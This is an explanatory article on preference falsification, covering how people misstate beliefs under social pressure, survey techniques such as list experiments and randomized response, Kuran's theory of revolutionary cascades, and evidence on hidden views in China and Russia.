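# The gap between what people believe and what they say or do under incentives and group loyalty

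## Private belief, public statement and action

People sometimes say things they do not believe, or act against their own wishes, when someone is watching or when something they value depends on what they say or do. Social psychologists have studied this gap between words, deeds and views since the 1930s. Survey researchers, economists and political scientists study it too, because much of what they know about income, health, prejudice and voting comes from asking people. The gap matters to anyone who has to infer what people think or want from their words and actions, such as a pollster, an employer or an engineer training software on human ratings.

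In everyday talk, people do not separate private belief, private preference, professed belief and action. Suppose a manager buys new scheduling software and asks the staff what they think of it. Maria, an employee, thinks it will slow the team down. This is her private belief, what she takes to be true when no audience or reward affects her answer. She would like to keep the old spreadsheet, which is her private preference, what she wants under the same conditions. In the meeting she says the software will save everyone time. This is her professed belief, what she says she believes, in public or to a researcher. On Monday she enters her shifts in the new system, which is her action.

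Any two of belief, preference, statement and action can differ. Maria's belief and preference agree, but she could think the software better for the team and still want the spreadsheet, because she built it and colleagues come to her for help with it. Her statement contradicts her belief and misleads the manager about what she wants. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants under perceived social or political pressure. Her action also goes against her belief and preference, though it isn't dishonest if the manager has switched the spreadsheet off. Her statement matches her log-in record, but the manager would be mistaken to trust either as a guide to her view. If she had praised the software and quietly kept using the spreadsheet, her action would have been the better guide.

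### Three motives for misstatement

Survey researchers use the term social desirability bias for a systematic shift of answers toward what respondents think one ought to say. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the gap between a respondent's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect someone to judge it against a norm. The norm is the respondent's own estimate of what a typical member of their reference group thinks one should say. This estimate can be wrong, so answers can shift toward a norm that hardly anyone holds.

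Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives for answering dishonestly. The first is material, since an honest answer can have tangible consequences. A benefit claimant who admits to fraud may lose the benefit, and a worker who admits to having no valid visa may risk deportation. Respondents may also shade their answers in the hope of gaining something from the researchers later. The second is social image, where respondents worry about what other people will think, apart from anything those people might do. The third is self-image, where an honest answer would clash with the kind of person the respondent prefers to be.

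Anonymity weakens the first two motives if respondents believe in it, but they have some reason to doubt it. Researchers found in 2013 that worker ID numbers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market widely used for surveys, could reveal personal information. An older calculation showed that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of the US population. The self-image motive would remain even if anonymity were perfect and everyone trusted it, because respondents still know what they answered. Someone who thinks of themselves as a responsible citizen may not want to admit, even to themselves, that they did not vote.

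In an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey and compared their answers with the official record of who had voted. On the telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web, which suggests that roughly two thirds of the overclaiming persisted without an interviewer. Self-image may not explain all of the false claims on the web, since suspicious respondents could have guessed that their answers were traceable, and some people may have misremembered. Random carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because only 0.3% in each group falsely denied having voted.

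Self-image can also change what people believe before anyone asks them about it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that people attend selectively to flattering information and recall it more readily. After enough of this, a person's belief has changed, and they report the new belief quite accurately.

### A minimal model

A small model makes the trade-off between honesty and pressure exact. A person holds a private view b and faces a norm n, both on a scale from 0 to 100. They choose a statement s that makes the following cost as small as possible:

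(s − b)² + λ(s − n)²

The first term is the discomfort of departing from one's own view, and the second is the penalty for departing from the norm. The number λ (lambda) measures how heavily the penalty weighs against the discomfort. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives 2(s − b) + 2λ(s − n) = 0, and therefore

s = (b + λn)/(1 + λ)

The statement is a weighted average of the private view and the norm. If a person privately rates a policy at 20 and the norm is 80, they say 50 when λ = 1, because honesty and pressure count equally. When λ = 3, they say (20 + 240)/4 = 65. With no pressure (λ = 0) they say 20, and as λ grows their answer approaches 80 without reaching it.

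This last feature requires a continuous scale. If the only answers allowed were 20 and 80, the penalty would be λ × 60² for the honest answer and 60² for the conforming one, so the person would tell the truth when λ was below 1 and conform when it was above 1. Pressure can therefore build slowly without changing the answer to a yes-or-no question, until the answer suddenly switches.

*How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) analyses the same quadratic penalty in a network, where each person has a fixed internal opinion and incurs a penalty for disagreeing with what their neighbours express. Adding up those penalties gives the formula above, with n as the weighted average of the neighbours' statements and λ as the total weight on them. In one of the paper's examples, three people stand in a row with internal opinions equivalent to 0, 50 and 100 on the present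 scale. Once everyone has adjusted to everyone else, they say 25, 50 and 75, so their statements span half the range of their views and only the middle person is candid. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) also allows for people who counter-conform, misstating their opinion to stand apart from their neighbours. A slightly negative λ produces this effect in the formula. At λ = −0.2, for example, the person with a private view of 20 says 5.

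An observer cannot work out a private view from a statement alone. Someone who privately holds 50 and feels no pressure says 50, and so does the person with a private view of 20 at λ = 1. Solving the model for the private view gives b = s − λ(n − s), which for a statement of 50 and a norm of 80 is 50 − 30λ. Every λ from 0 to 5/3 therefore gives a different private view between 50 and 0, all consistent with the statement. The observer also needs to know the norm and the strength of the pressure. Even knowing λ would not identify the source of the pressure, since fear of a fine and a wish to think well of oneself can produce the same value. This difficulty also arises whenever anyone infers preferences from rewarded behaviour.

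### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

The best-known demonstration that what people do can differ from what they say is a study that Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, published in 1934. Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, when the law restricted Chinese immigration and hostile stereotypes were common. According to the lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour*, the three visited 251 establishments: 67 hotels, auto camps and tourist homes, and 184 restaurants and cafés. All but one, an auto camp, served them, and LaPiere judged that 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

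Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the establishment to ask whether it would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, 9 were undecided and 1 said yes. To check whether the visit had influenced the answers, LaPiere also collected replies from 128 places that the couple had not visited. These replies were nearly the same, with 113 refusals, 14 undecided and 1 yes.

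The study's design leaves several possible explanations for this striking contrast. The most damaging objection, raised by the psychologist Dillehay in 1973, is that the person who answered the letter may not have served the couple. If an owner wrote "no" but a waiter had brought the food, neither contradicted themselves. About half the establishments never replied, and their answers might have differed. LaPiere's letter was also about an entire category of people, whereas the staff met two well-dressed, charming guests who spoke unaccented English and were usually accompanied by LaPiere, a white American professor. His presence cannot fully explain the results, since the couple obtained service 31 times without him.

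Even if each letter had come from the right person, it would be unclear which response was false. The owners may have been prejudiced and served the couple out of politeness or for the money, or they may not have minded much and written what they thought a respectable establishment ought to write. LaPiere leaned toward trusting the behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers have commonly misunderstood the study as showing a conflict between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so the conflict was between the true attitude and whatever the questionnaire had measured. On the definitions used here, the letters were professed beliefs and the service was action, and LaPiere did not observe anyone's private view.

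A more recent study repeated the contrast with bed-and-breakfast owners. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, report that owners refused or ignored emails about a honeymoon booking more often when the sender seemed to be a man in a same-sex relationship than when he seemed to be heterosexual. They found no such difference for women. When the researchers telephoned a different set of establishments, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. Both the emails and the calls were requests for a room, so the result reflects the greater difficulty of refusing a live person more than a gap between saying and doing.

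### Inconsistency is not insincerity

Two responses, such as a statement and an action, are inconsistent when they conflict. A statement is insincere when the speaker does not believe it at the time. Inconsistency and insincerity can occur separately, since a careful liar can be consistent and an honest person can fail to do what they said they would. People's actions can differ from their words for at least four ordinary reasons that don't involve lying.

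An attitude may fail to predict behaviour because it is weak, or too general to settle the particular act. A 1969 review by Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour rarely exceeded .30, and many psychologists took this as a reason to give up on attitudes. Ajzen and colleagues think the early studies mostly erred by comparing general attitudes with specific acts. They cite an analysis of eight experiments in which general attitudes toward an object correlated at .13 with a single act, while attitudes toward the act itself correlated at .54. For example, a woman's opinion of taking the pill in the next two years predicts fairly well whether she will take it, and much better than her opinion of birth control in general. The strength of an attitude also matters. In one experiment, people's stated interest in various puzzles predicted which ones they later chose about twice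 as well when they had tried the puzzles as when they had only seen them described.

Another explanation for the gap is that some actions are harder than others. Donald Campbell, a psychologist, argued in 1963 that LaPiere's innkeepers may have been consistent. Turning someone away at the desk is harder than doing so by letter, so a moderately prejudiced person would do only the latter. This explanation does not cover every case. When Ajzen and two co-workers asked people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money, some agreed only to the hypothetical request. On Campbell's account, these people should have had lukewarm attitudes toward contributing, but their attitudes were as favourable as those of the people who paid.

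Forgetting may also explain why people don't do what they say they will. Among people who say that they intend to exercise, use condoms or attend a cancer screening, between 26% and 57% do not follow through, whereas those who say they do not intend to rarely do it anyway. This pattern could arise because some people claim intentions they don't have to be polite, or because sincere people forget, as many of those who fail say they did. Asking people to specify when, where and how they will act raises success by about 0.65 standard deviations across 94 samples, which is evidence against the view that most of them never meant to act. Planning may not work by helping people remember, though. In a study of returning a short survey, an explicit promise worked just as well as a plan.

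A person's honest answer can change with the circumstances, even within a single interview. *Attitudes vs. Actions Versus Attitudes vs. Attitudes*, an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, describes a 1969 survey of 640 white Detroit residents about racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13% accepted it in principle, but 41% accepted it if it was necessary for harmony in the firm, and 52% if most of the white workers favoured it. The 13% figure may be low partly because some respondents were embarrassed to admit they accepted discrimination. But a respondent who disliked discrimination, and disliked conflict at work even more, could have given all three answers sincerely.

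A more telling test of insincerity than finding a contradiction is to ask the same question while changing who will see the answer or how it will be rewarded, then check whether the answer changes. A contradiction alone does not show insincerity. Answers might change because people fear punishment, conform to what others seem to think, or want to cheer for their party. Group loyalty and self-interest can also change the private belief itself, through self-persuasion or reasoning that protects a person's standing in the group. In that case, changing the audience may reveal no gap.

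## How hidden beliefs are measured

Researchers measure hidden beliefs by changing who can see respondents' answers or what respondents earn for them. Each method removes only some motives for misstatement, and most can also change answers for reasons unrelated to honesty.

### Private and public answers

The simplest technique is to assign people at random to answer in private or in public. The two groups then hold much the same views on average, so any large difference between their answers comes from the audience. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, used this design to study college students' views on sensitive political topics. Before the assignment, every student decided how much of a possible $100 to share with Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for LGBTQ people in sport. Braghieri then told the private group that their answers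 would stay anonymous and hinted to the public group that theirs would not. The two groups reported different attitudes, and according to Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure*, the public statements were 30% to 50% less informative than the private ones.

The same design works with actions. In an experiment in Fiorin's dissertation, participants could earn a bonus by agreeing to a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Those who expected the surveyor to see their choice authorised the donation less often than those who expected anonymity.

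Privacy removes the material and social-image motives only for people who believe their answers are private. If being watched shifts answers by 20 points, but half the private group thinks someone is watching, the measured gap between the public and private groups will be only about 10 points. Stronger assurances may not help, since Bursztyn and colleagues warn that emphasizing anonymity can signal that a question is sensitive and make people more guarded. Comparing the two groups also won't reveal the self-image motive, because it affects both.

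### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without requiring anyone to state it. Suppose researchers want to know how many residents of a city support its mayor. They show half the respondents four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus "I support the mayor". Everyone reports only how many apply to them. If the average is 1.9 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, the added statement accounts for the extra 0.6, which implies that 60% of residents support the mayor. If 90% say they do when asked directly, the gap between stated and estimated support is 30 percentage points.

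Someone who answers "three" has not revealed whether the statement about the mayor is one of the three they accept. This protects respondents from punishment and embarrassment, but they may still answer falsely to protect their self-image. The protection also fails for anyone whose true answer is "five", because that would reveal that they accept every statement. Researchers therefore include some statements that almost everyone would accept and others that almost everyone would reject.

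This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 item, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the mayor's support runs from about 51% to 69%. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a standard error of 0.7 points. A 30-point gap is still clear, but a 5-point gap could easily be noise.

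Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a typical list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting bias in direct answers only if that bias exceeds 16 percentage points. When they compared lists with direct questions across 30 years of studies, the biases were typically smaller than 10 points. Many list experiments are therefore too small to reliably detect the bias they are meant to measure. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them, roughly halves the variance.

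Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The basic list had four campaign experiences, such as meeting a politician. Some respondents' lists added receiving money from a party or politician, and others' added voting for someone because of such money. The counts imply that about 20% received money and about 23% voted because of it. The true share swayed by money cannot exceed the share who received it, but with standard errors of about 5 points, this reversal could easily occur by chance. Only the estimate for being swayed was clearly higher than the share who said so when asked directly, which suggests that people were readier to admit taking money than to admit that it influenced their vote.

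Lists also take more effort to answer than direct questions, and some respondents don't make that effort. If they pick numbers at random, their answers average 2 on a four-item list and 2.5 on a five-item list, and the difference implies that 50% of them hold the view, whatever they think. Kuhn and Vivyan show how this distorts the estimate in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*. If 10% of people have done something and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the list gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, and a researcher could mistake the extra 8 points for more honest answers.

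Carelessness can lower an estimate too, an effect known as artificial deflation. Researchers can check for it with placebo lists, where the added statement is one that people should have no reason to misreport. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the mayor's result, though, because three quarters of respondents would have to answer at random to turn true support of 90% into an estimate of 60%.

### Randomized response

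Randomized response uses chance to hide each person's answer. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads they say truthfully whether they have ever used illegal drugs, and on tails they say "yes" regardless. If 20 of 100 people say "no", all 20 must have flipped heads. About 50 people will have flipped heads, so about 30 of those 50, or 60%, have used drugs. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person has used drugs, so the method should reduce the same motives as a list does.

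The original version, which *Do they really wash their hands?* describes, used a hidden spinner. With probability p it tells the respondent to answer whether they have ever used a cheat sheet in an exam, and otherwise whether they have never used one. If a share π of people have cheated, the share saying "yes" is

y = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and therefore π = (y − 1 + p)/(2p − 1). With p = 0.7 and 40% saying "yes", the estimate is 0.1/0.4 = 25%. A newer variant, the crosswise model, needs no spinner. Respondents consider a sensitive question together with a harmless one whose frequency the researchers know, and report only whether their two answers are the same. The formula is unchanged, with p now standing for the share who would say "yes" to the harmless question.

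This method works only if people follow its odd instructions and trust it to keep them anonymous. In experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, more than 79% of respondents said they had completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to make them completely anonymous. Some people refuse to say "yes" when the coin flip requires it, because it feels like a confession. These refusals can make the estimate negative. If nobody in the drug example had used drugs and 60 people said "no", the estimate would be −20%. One study estimated that −26% of its participants had lied about where they were.

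### Checks against records

A technique that produces more admissions is not necessarily more accurate, because some people may admit to things out of confusion. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore reviewed studies that compared each person's answer with evidence of what that person had done. They report the false negative rate, which is the share of denials among people who did something, and the false positive rate, which is the share of admissions among people who did not. For lists and coin flips, which hide individual answers, researchers use that evidence to separate the two groups and then estimate the error rate in each.

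*Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) linked a survey of entrepreneurs in Uganda to the registries of two tax authorities. According to the records, 43% of the firms had evaded tax, but 85% of the evaders denied it when asked directly. Some may not have known that they owed anything, although the interviewers read out a standard explanation of the tax rules to make this less likely.

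| Method | Estimated evasion | False negative rate | False positive rate | Firms classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| List experiment | 20% | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Randomized response | 30% | 65% | 27% | 57% |

Randomized response gives the estimate closest to the true rate of 43%, but individual records show that most of the admissions it adds are false. For every 1,000 firms, switching to it from the direct question adds about 86 true admissions and 125 false ones. Assuming that every firm was honest, without asking anyone, would have been right 57% of the time. Markhof and colleagues conclude that the methods produce very different estimates but are about equally accurate. They also found that making a question slightly more complex caused many more errors.

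People overreport acts they are proud of. In studies from Norway, Britain and New Zealand, between 26% and 29% of non-voters claimed to have voted, while at most 2% of voters said they had not. Faulty memory may account for some of the false claims.

The British and New Zealand figures come from Kuhn and Vivyan, who checked the answers of respondents in London and New Zealand against electoral rolls after the 2017 elections. Their direct questions already tried to make it easier to admit not voting by mentioning that many people had not managed to vote. They found no evidence that list experiments reduced false claims of voting, though the sample included few non-voters. The list experiments also misclassified about 8% of voters as non-voters, compared with less than 2% for the direct questions.

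The lists produced totals closer to the official figures than direct questions did, but in New Zealand the list did so by miscounting some voters as non-voters. The direct question there understated the official rate of non-voting by 15.8 points, and the list understated it by 10.2. Most of the shortfall had little to do with lying, because only 6% of survey respondents were non-voters.

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) gave people a chance to cheat for money, then asked whether they had. In one game, online participants privately predicted the roll of a die and won $2 if they reported a correct prediction. Since a sixth of predictions should be right by luck, the excess of reported wins shows how many people cheated, though not which ones. About a quarter of participants cheated, but only 2% admitted it when asked directly. Compared with direct questions, the crosswise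 model lowered the false negative rate from 90% to 72% but raised the false positive rate from zero to 11%. In a second game, the researchers recorded each roll, so they could identify the cheaters. None of the three versions of randomized response they tried outperformed direct questions overall.

Some evidence favours the indirect methods. Among people known to have committed social security fraud, 25% admitted it in a face-to-face interview, compared with 43% and 49% under two versions of randomized response. However, everyone in the sample was guilty, so even a "yes" given out of confusion counted as a correct answer. Kuhn and Vivyan expect lists to be more accurate than direct questions when a topic is much more sensitive than voting, or when far more people have something to hide. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that test lists against individual records, the Uganda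 study and the voting study, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question.

Records can't verify every answer. In London, Kuhn and Vivyan could establish whether respondents had voted in only 82% of cases, partly because some were not on the roll or had given different details. Records also cover only acts, so researchers can use them to check what Floridians say about voting by post, but not to find out what people privately think of a president or a policy.

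### Paying for accurate answers

Researchers can encourage honest answers to factual questions by paying for correct ones. In a pay-for-correct experiment, they offer this money to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers with those of respondents who get no offer. Suppose someone is 80% sure that unemployment fell last year but enjoys saying that it rose. This enjoyment is an expressive payoff, a benefit people get from endorsing a position whether or not it is true. With a $1 prize, the honest answer earns 80 cents on average and the other answer earns 20 cents, so the respondent will be honest only if the expressive payoff is worth less than the 60-cent difference.

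With a prize r for a correct answer and a degree of confidence p, a person will switch to the honest answer only if the expressive payoff from the insincere one is below r(2p − 1). For someone who is only 55% sure and is offered $1, that threshold is 10 cents. Small prizes therefore do little to change the answers of people who are unsure, and an answer that stays the same may still be insincere.

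If payment changes a person's answer, the original answer may not have been a lie. Payment gives people a reason to look up the answer. Researchers try to prevent this with time limits and detect it by adding questions that hardly anyone could answer unaided. Payment also gives people a reason to guess what the researcher believes. A person who thinks the government invents its unemployment figures might report the official number for the money while still disbelieving it. Naming the official source in the question helps, because respondents can then report the published figure without endorsing it.

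A harder problem is that people may think more carefully when money is at stake. Someone asked about the economy under a president they dislike might remember a factory that closed and sincerely conclude that unemployment is up. If offered a dollar for the correct answer, they might also remember two neighbours who recently found work. Their original answer would then be a congenial inference (a party-friendly conclusion reached through biased recall) rather than a misreport. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an experiment in which payment greatly reduced people's tendency to forget unflattering information, so money can affect what people recall as well as what they report. Payment has narrowed the gap between party supporters' answers in several survey experiments, but this alone does not show that they had been lying.

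Researchers can prevent people from looking up the answer by having them bet on a figure not yet published, such as next month's official unemployment rate, and paying the winners once it appears. The bet can still make people think harder. It also measures a forecast, so someone who thinks the economy is in poor shape now may sincerely bet on an improvement.

Researchers can't reward correct answers to questions of opinion, because there are none. The Bayesian Truth Serum instead pays for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. In the Uganda survey, it barely changed the estimate for tax evasion, which was 10% with this method and 9% with the direct question.

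### Honesty requests and the question people want to answer

Researchers can also ask people to be honest or have them sign a pledge. This costs nothing and gives nobody a reason to look up answers. It can work on someone who was misreporting for fun, but people who fear punishment or want to support their party can ignore the request without losing anything. Asking people to be accurate, rather than sincere, may make them think harder, as payment can.

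Some respondents give an answer they do not believe because they would rather answer a different question. In 2011, Gal and Rucker gave the example of a diner who has had terrible food and excellent service. If the restaurant asks only about the service, the diner may rate it badly to complain about the food. Letting the diner rate the food first removes this motive. Similarly, a political survey might ask whether the president is doing a good job before asking whether unemployment has risen.

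This works only if the researchers guess correctly what people are eager to say. The opening question can also remind respondents of things they would not otherwise have considered, or make them realise that the later question is narrower than they had thought. Either effect would change even sincere answers.

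## Hiding views for fear of punishment

Where a government punishes its critics, people who dislike it have reason to praise it in public. Their praise makes opposition look rare to everyone else, and therefore dangerous to join. Timur Kuran, who coined the term preference falsification in 1987, built a theory of revolution on this effect. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he set out to explain why the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who led them.

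### When people switch sides

In Kuran's theory, a person choosing which side to support publicly could consider the outcome they want, the reputation their statement will earn them and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. Kuran leaves out the outcome because one ordinary person's statement barely affects who governs a large country. Supporters of each side reward their fellow supporters, so joining a larger side does more for a person's reputation. The further a statement is from what the person wants, the more satisfaction they lose by making it.

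Let x be someone's private preference, on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), and let S be the share of people they expect to support the opposition in public. They side with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here f(S) and f(1 − S) are the reputational benefits of supporting the opposition and the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S, the share of public opposition, grows, the benefit of supporting the opposition rises and the benefit of supporting the government falls. Each person therefore has a threshold, the value of S at which they switch to the opposition in public. Granovetter (1978) had already used the term for riots, where a person's threshold is the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves.

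Suppose a side's approval is worth 10 points when everyone supports it and proportionally less when fewer people do, and complete honesty is worth 6 points. Let x be how much a person privately agrees with the opposition, from 0 to 1. That person will publicly support the opposition once the share of people doing so reaches 0.8 − 0.6x. This threshold is 20% for someone who fully agrees with the opposition and 50% for someone halfway between the sides. The government's most sincere supporter switches at 80%, and then publicly backs the opposition while privately favoring the government. If reputation counted twice as much, even the most committed opponent of the government would wait for 35%.

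The economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory left honesty out, so it implies that everyone facing the same rewards would change sides at the same time. Kuran objects that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once, and that some stayed loyal even after his fall, at great risk.

### A cascade among ten people

In a hypothetical group of ten people, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must be protesting before they will join. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. Ana, whose threshold is 0, protests whatever the others do, so 10% of the group is protesting. Ben and Carla, whose thresholds are 20%, stay at home, and so does everyone else.

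Then the police mistreat Ben's brother, and Ben's threshold falls to 10%. He joins Ana, which raises dissent to 20%, enough for Carla to join. That raises it to 30%, so the next person joins, and this continues until nine people are protesting. Only the person with a threshold of 100% stays out. A small change in one man's feelings has raised public dissent from 10% to 90%.

If Carla's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, Ben would have joined Ana and the protest would have stopped at 20%. Before Ben changed his mind, an observer would have seen one protester in either case and could not have told the two groups apart.

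Discontent can also grow a great deal without anyone noticing. If the six people with thresholds between 30% and 80% became angry enough to join at 20%, Ana would still be protesting alone. A false rumour could bring the others out, even with the original thresholds. If everyone came to believe that 20% were already protesting, Ben and Carla would join Ana, and the resulting 30% would set off the same cascade. Kuran sees creating such expectations as one of the main tasks of a revolutionary leader. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian opposition from exile, organised strikes and demonstrations to convince people that the Shah would soon fall.

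### Surprise and hindsight

Few people saw the Shah's fall coming. In September 1977, 16 months before he left the country, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Even Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired the following April.

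Kuran's explanation is that Iranians had hidden their views from the government, foreign observers and one another. The theory also suggests why a revolution can follow concessions. Shortly before the revolution, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals. Such measures make dissent less dangerous, which lowers people's thresholds for protesting. Hardship by itself may not lower them, because a hungry person who expects to protest alone has little to gain. Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between discontent and collective violence.

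After a revolution, people can safely admit that they opposed the old government, and they have reason to exaggerate how early they did so. Historians then find grievances everywhere, and the revolution looks inevitable. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same reasoning to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. He argues that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of their governments, misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

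One objection is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the theory can fit any outcome afterwards. If a government falls, one can say the thresholds were close together, and if it survives, that there was a gap between them. Kuran answered in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) that the theory predicts revolutions will keep surprising people. Anyone who could accurately forecast when revolutions will happen would refute it.

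This answer defends the claim that revolutions are unpredictable, but not the explanation for it. Revolutions could also be hard to predict because people sincerely support a government until a crisis changes their minds. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart using historical evidence. For example, Kuran relies on accounts that prominent Iranians gave after the revolution to infer that many of them had privately resented having to join the Shah's political party. By his own argument, people then had good reason to exaggerate their earlier opposition.

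### A laboratory test

Researchers can avoid this difficulty in a laboratory by assigning the private preferences themselves. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) reports an experiment that did this with 288 students in 24 groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, the students chose X or Y and then learned how many in their group had chosen each. All of them began preferring X, and the computer then switched their preferences to Y, one member at a time, until the whole group preferred Y. In half the groups, one member's preference switched each round. In the other half, each round had a 75% chance of a switch. Students knew this rule and their own preference, but not who else had switched.

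Students who chose the option they preferred earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group making the same choice. If they chose against their preference, the $9 dropped to $3 in the low-pressure groups and $6.43 in the high-pressure groups. The first student to prefer Y in a high-pressure group could earn $6.43 by choosing X with everyone else, or 75 cents by choosing Y alone. Each group played the game twice, and students were paid for one randomly chosen round from each game.

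Students went against their private preference in about 10% of choices under low pressure. Under high pressure, this rose to 24% when preferences changed on a fixed schedule and 31% when the timing was random. High pressure also delayed the switch to Y but made it faster once it was under way. In the second game with the fixed schedule, low-pressure groups took 6 rounds on average before a quarter of their members chose Y, and 4 more before everyone did. High-pressure groups took 10.5 rounds to reach a quarter, but only 1 more to reach everyone. The 10.5 is somewhat inflated because a group that never switched was counted as switching just after the game ended.

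Two of the 12 high-pressure groups kept choosing X almost every time in both games, even after every member had come to prefer Y. They could have earned $9 each per round by switching together, but at most $6.43 by staying with X. One of these groups was on the fixed schedule, so from round 13 its members could work out that everyone preferred Y. The money they would lose by switching first was enough to keep them stuck, even without misjudging the majority. Uncertainty made little difference in other groups too. When Duffy and Lafky compared groups in which the same number of members had changed preference, those with random timing switched no later than those on the fixed schedule. However, these students still had a good idea of how many others had changed, which citizens of a dictatorship usually lack.

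The experiment confirms that rewards for conformity can keep a majority's views hidden, sometimes indefinitely, and that change can come quickly once it starts. It can't be used to estimate how many people hide their views in any real country.

### Support for the government in China

In direct surveys, around 90% of people in China say they support the Communist Party or trust the central government. To find out how many of them mean it, researchers ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020, using quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Respondents answered questions about the government directly and then in list experiments, where they reported only how many statements they agreed with.

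Measured support was much lower with the lists than with direct questions. The researchers put the average overstatement in direct answers at 28.5 percentage points in their introduction and 25.5 in their conclusion. Both figures are well above the 14-point average that Blair and colleagues found for support of authoritarian governments.

Other studies in China have found very different gaps. The political scientist Wenfang Tang used a list in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 and found a gap of only 4 points. The 2020 researchers argue that Tang's list gave people little protection because it contained statements that others could check, such as whether someone attends a sports match every week. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports on an online survey of 1,602 people in 2018, soon after China removed the limit on presidential terms, and cites two earlier online studies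 with gaps of 25 and 28 points.

| Survey | View | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts central government | 90% | 77% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts local government | 72% | 67% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% |
| Online surveys, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
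| Online surveys, 2020 | Thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

The term-limit figures leave out people who answered "neither support nor oppose" to the direct question. According to the list, 44% of them supported the change, so a neutral answer often concealed opposition.

Fear may not account for the whole gap, even if the lists are accurate. Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, or how much people adjust their behaviour to impress others. High self-monitors overstated their trust in the central government more than low self-monitors did, which suggests some respondents were following a norm of respect for authority. Self-monitoring made no clear difference to overstatement about local government or the term limit.

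The 2020 surveys asked about fear more directly. Of the 64% who said in June that they would not protest against the government, only 8% gave fear of the consequences as the reason, or about 5% of the whole sample. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies. Someone with both reasons could honestly choose support and still agree with the list experiment's statement about fear.

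### Placebo lists in Russia

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a face-to-face survey of about 1,600 Russians in January 2015. People saw a list of politicians and said how many they supported, without having to name them. Those whose list had three politicians other than Vladimir Putin supported 1.11 on average, and those whose list also included him supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, close to the 86% who said so when asked directly. The researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly genuine.

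When they repeated the survey in 2020 and 2021, the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. Russia had become more repressive in the meantime, so the wider gap could have meant that many more people were pretending to support Putin. But Frye and colleagues had also run placebo lists, which replaced Putin with someone Russians should have no reason to lie about. These figures included Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader; Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982; and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate.

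| Survey | Person | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
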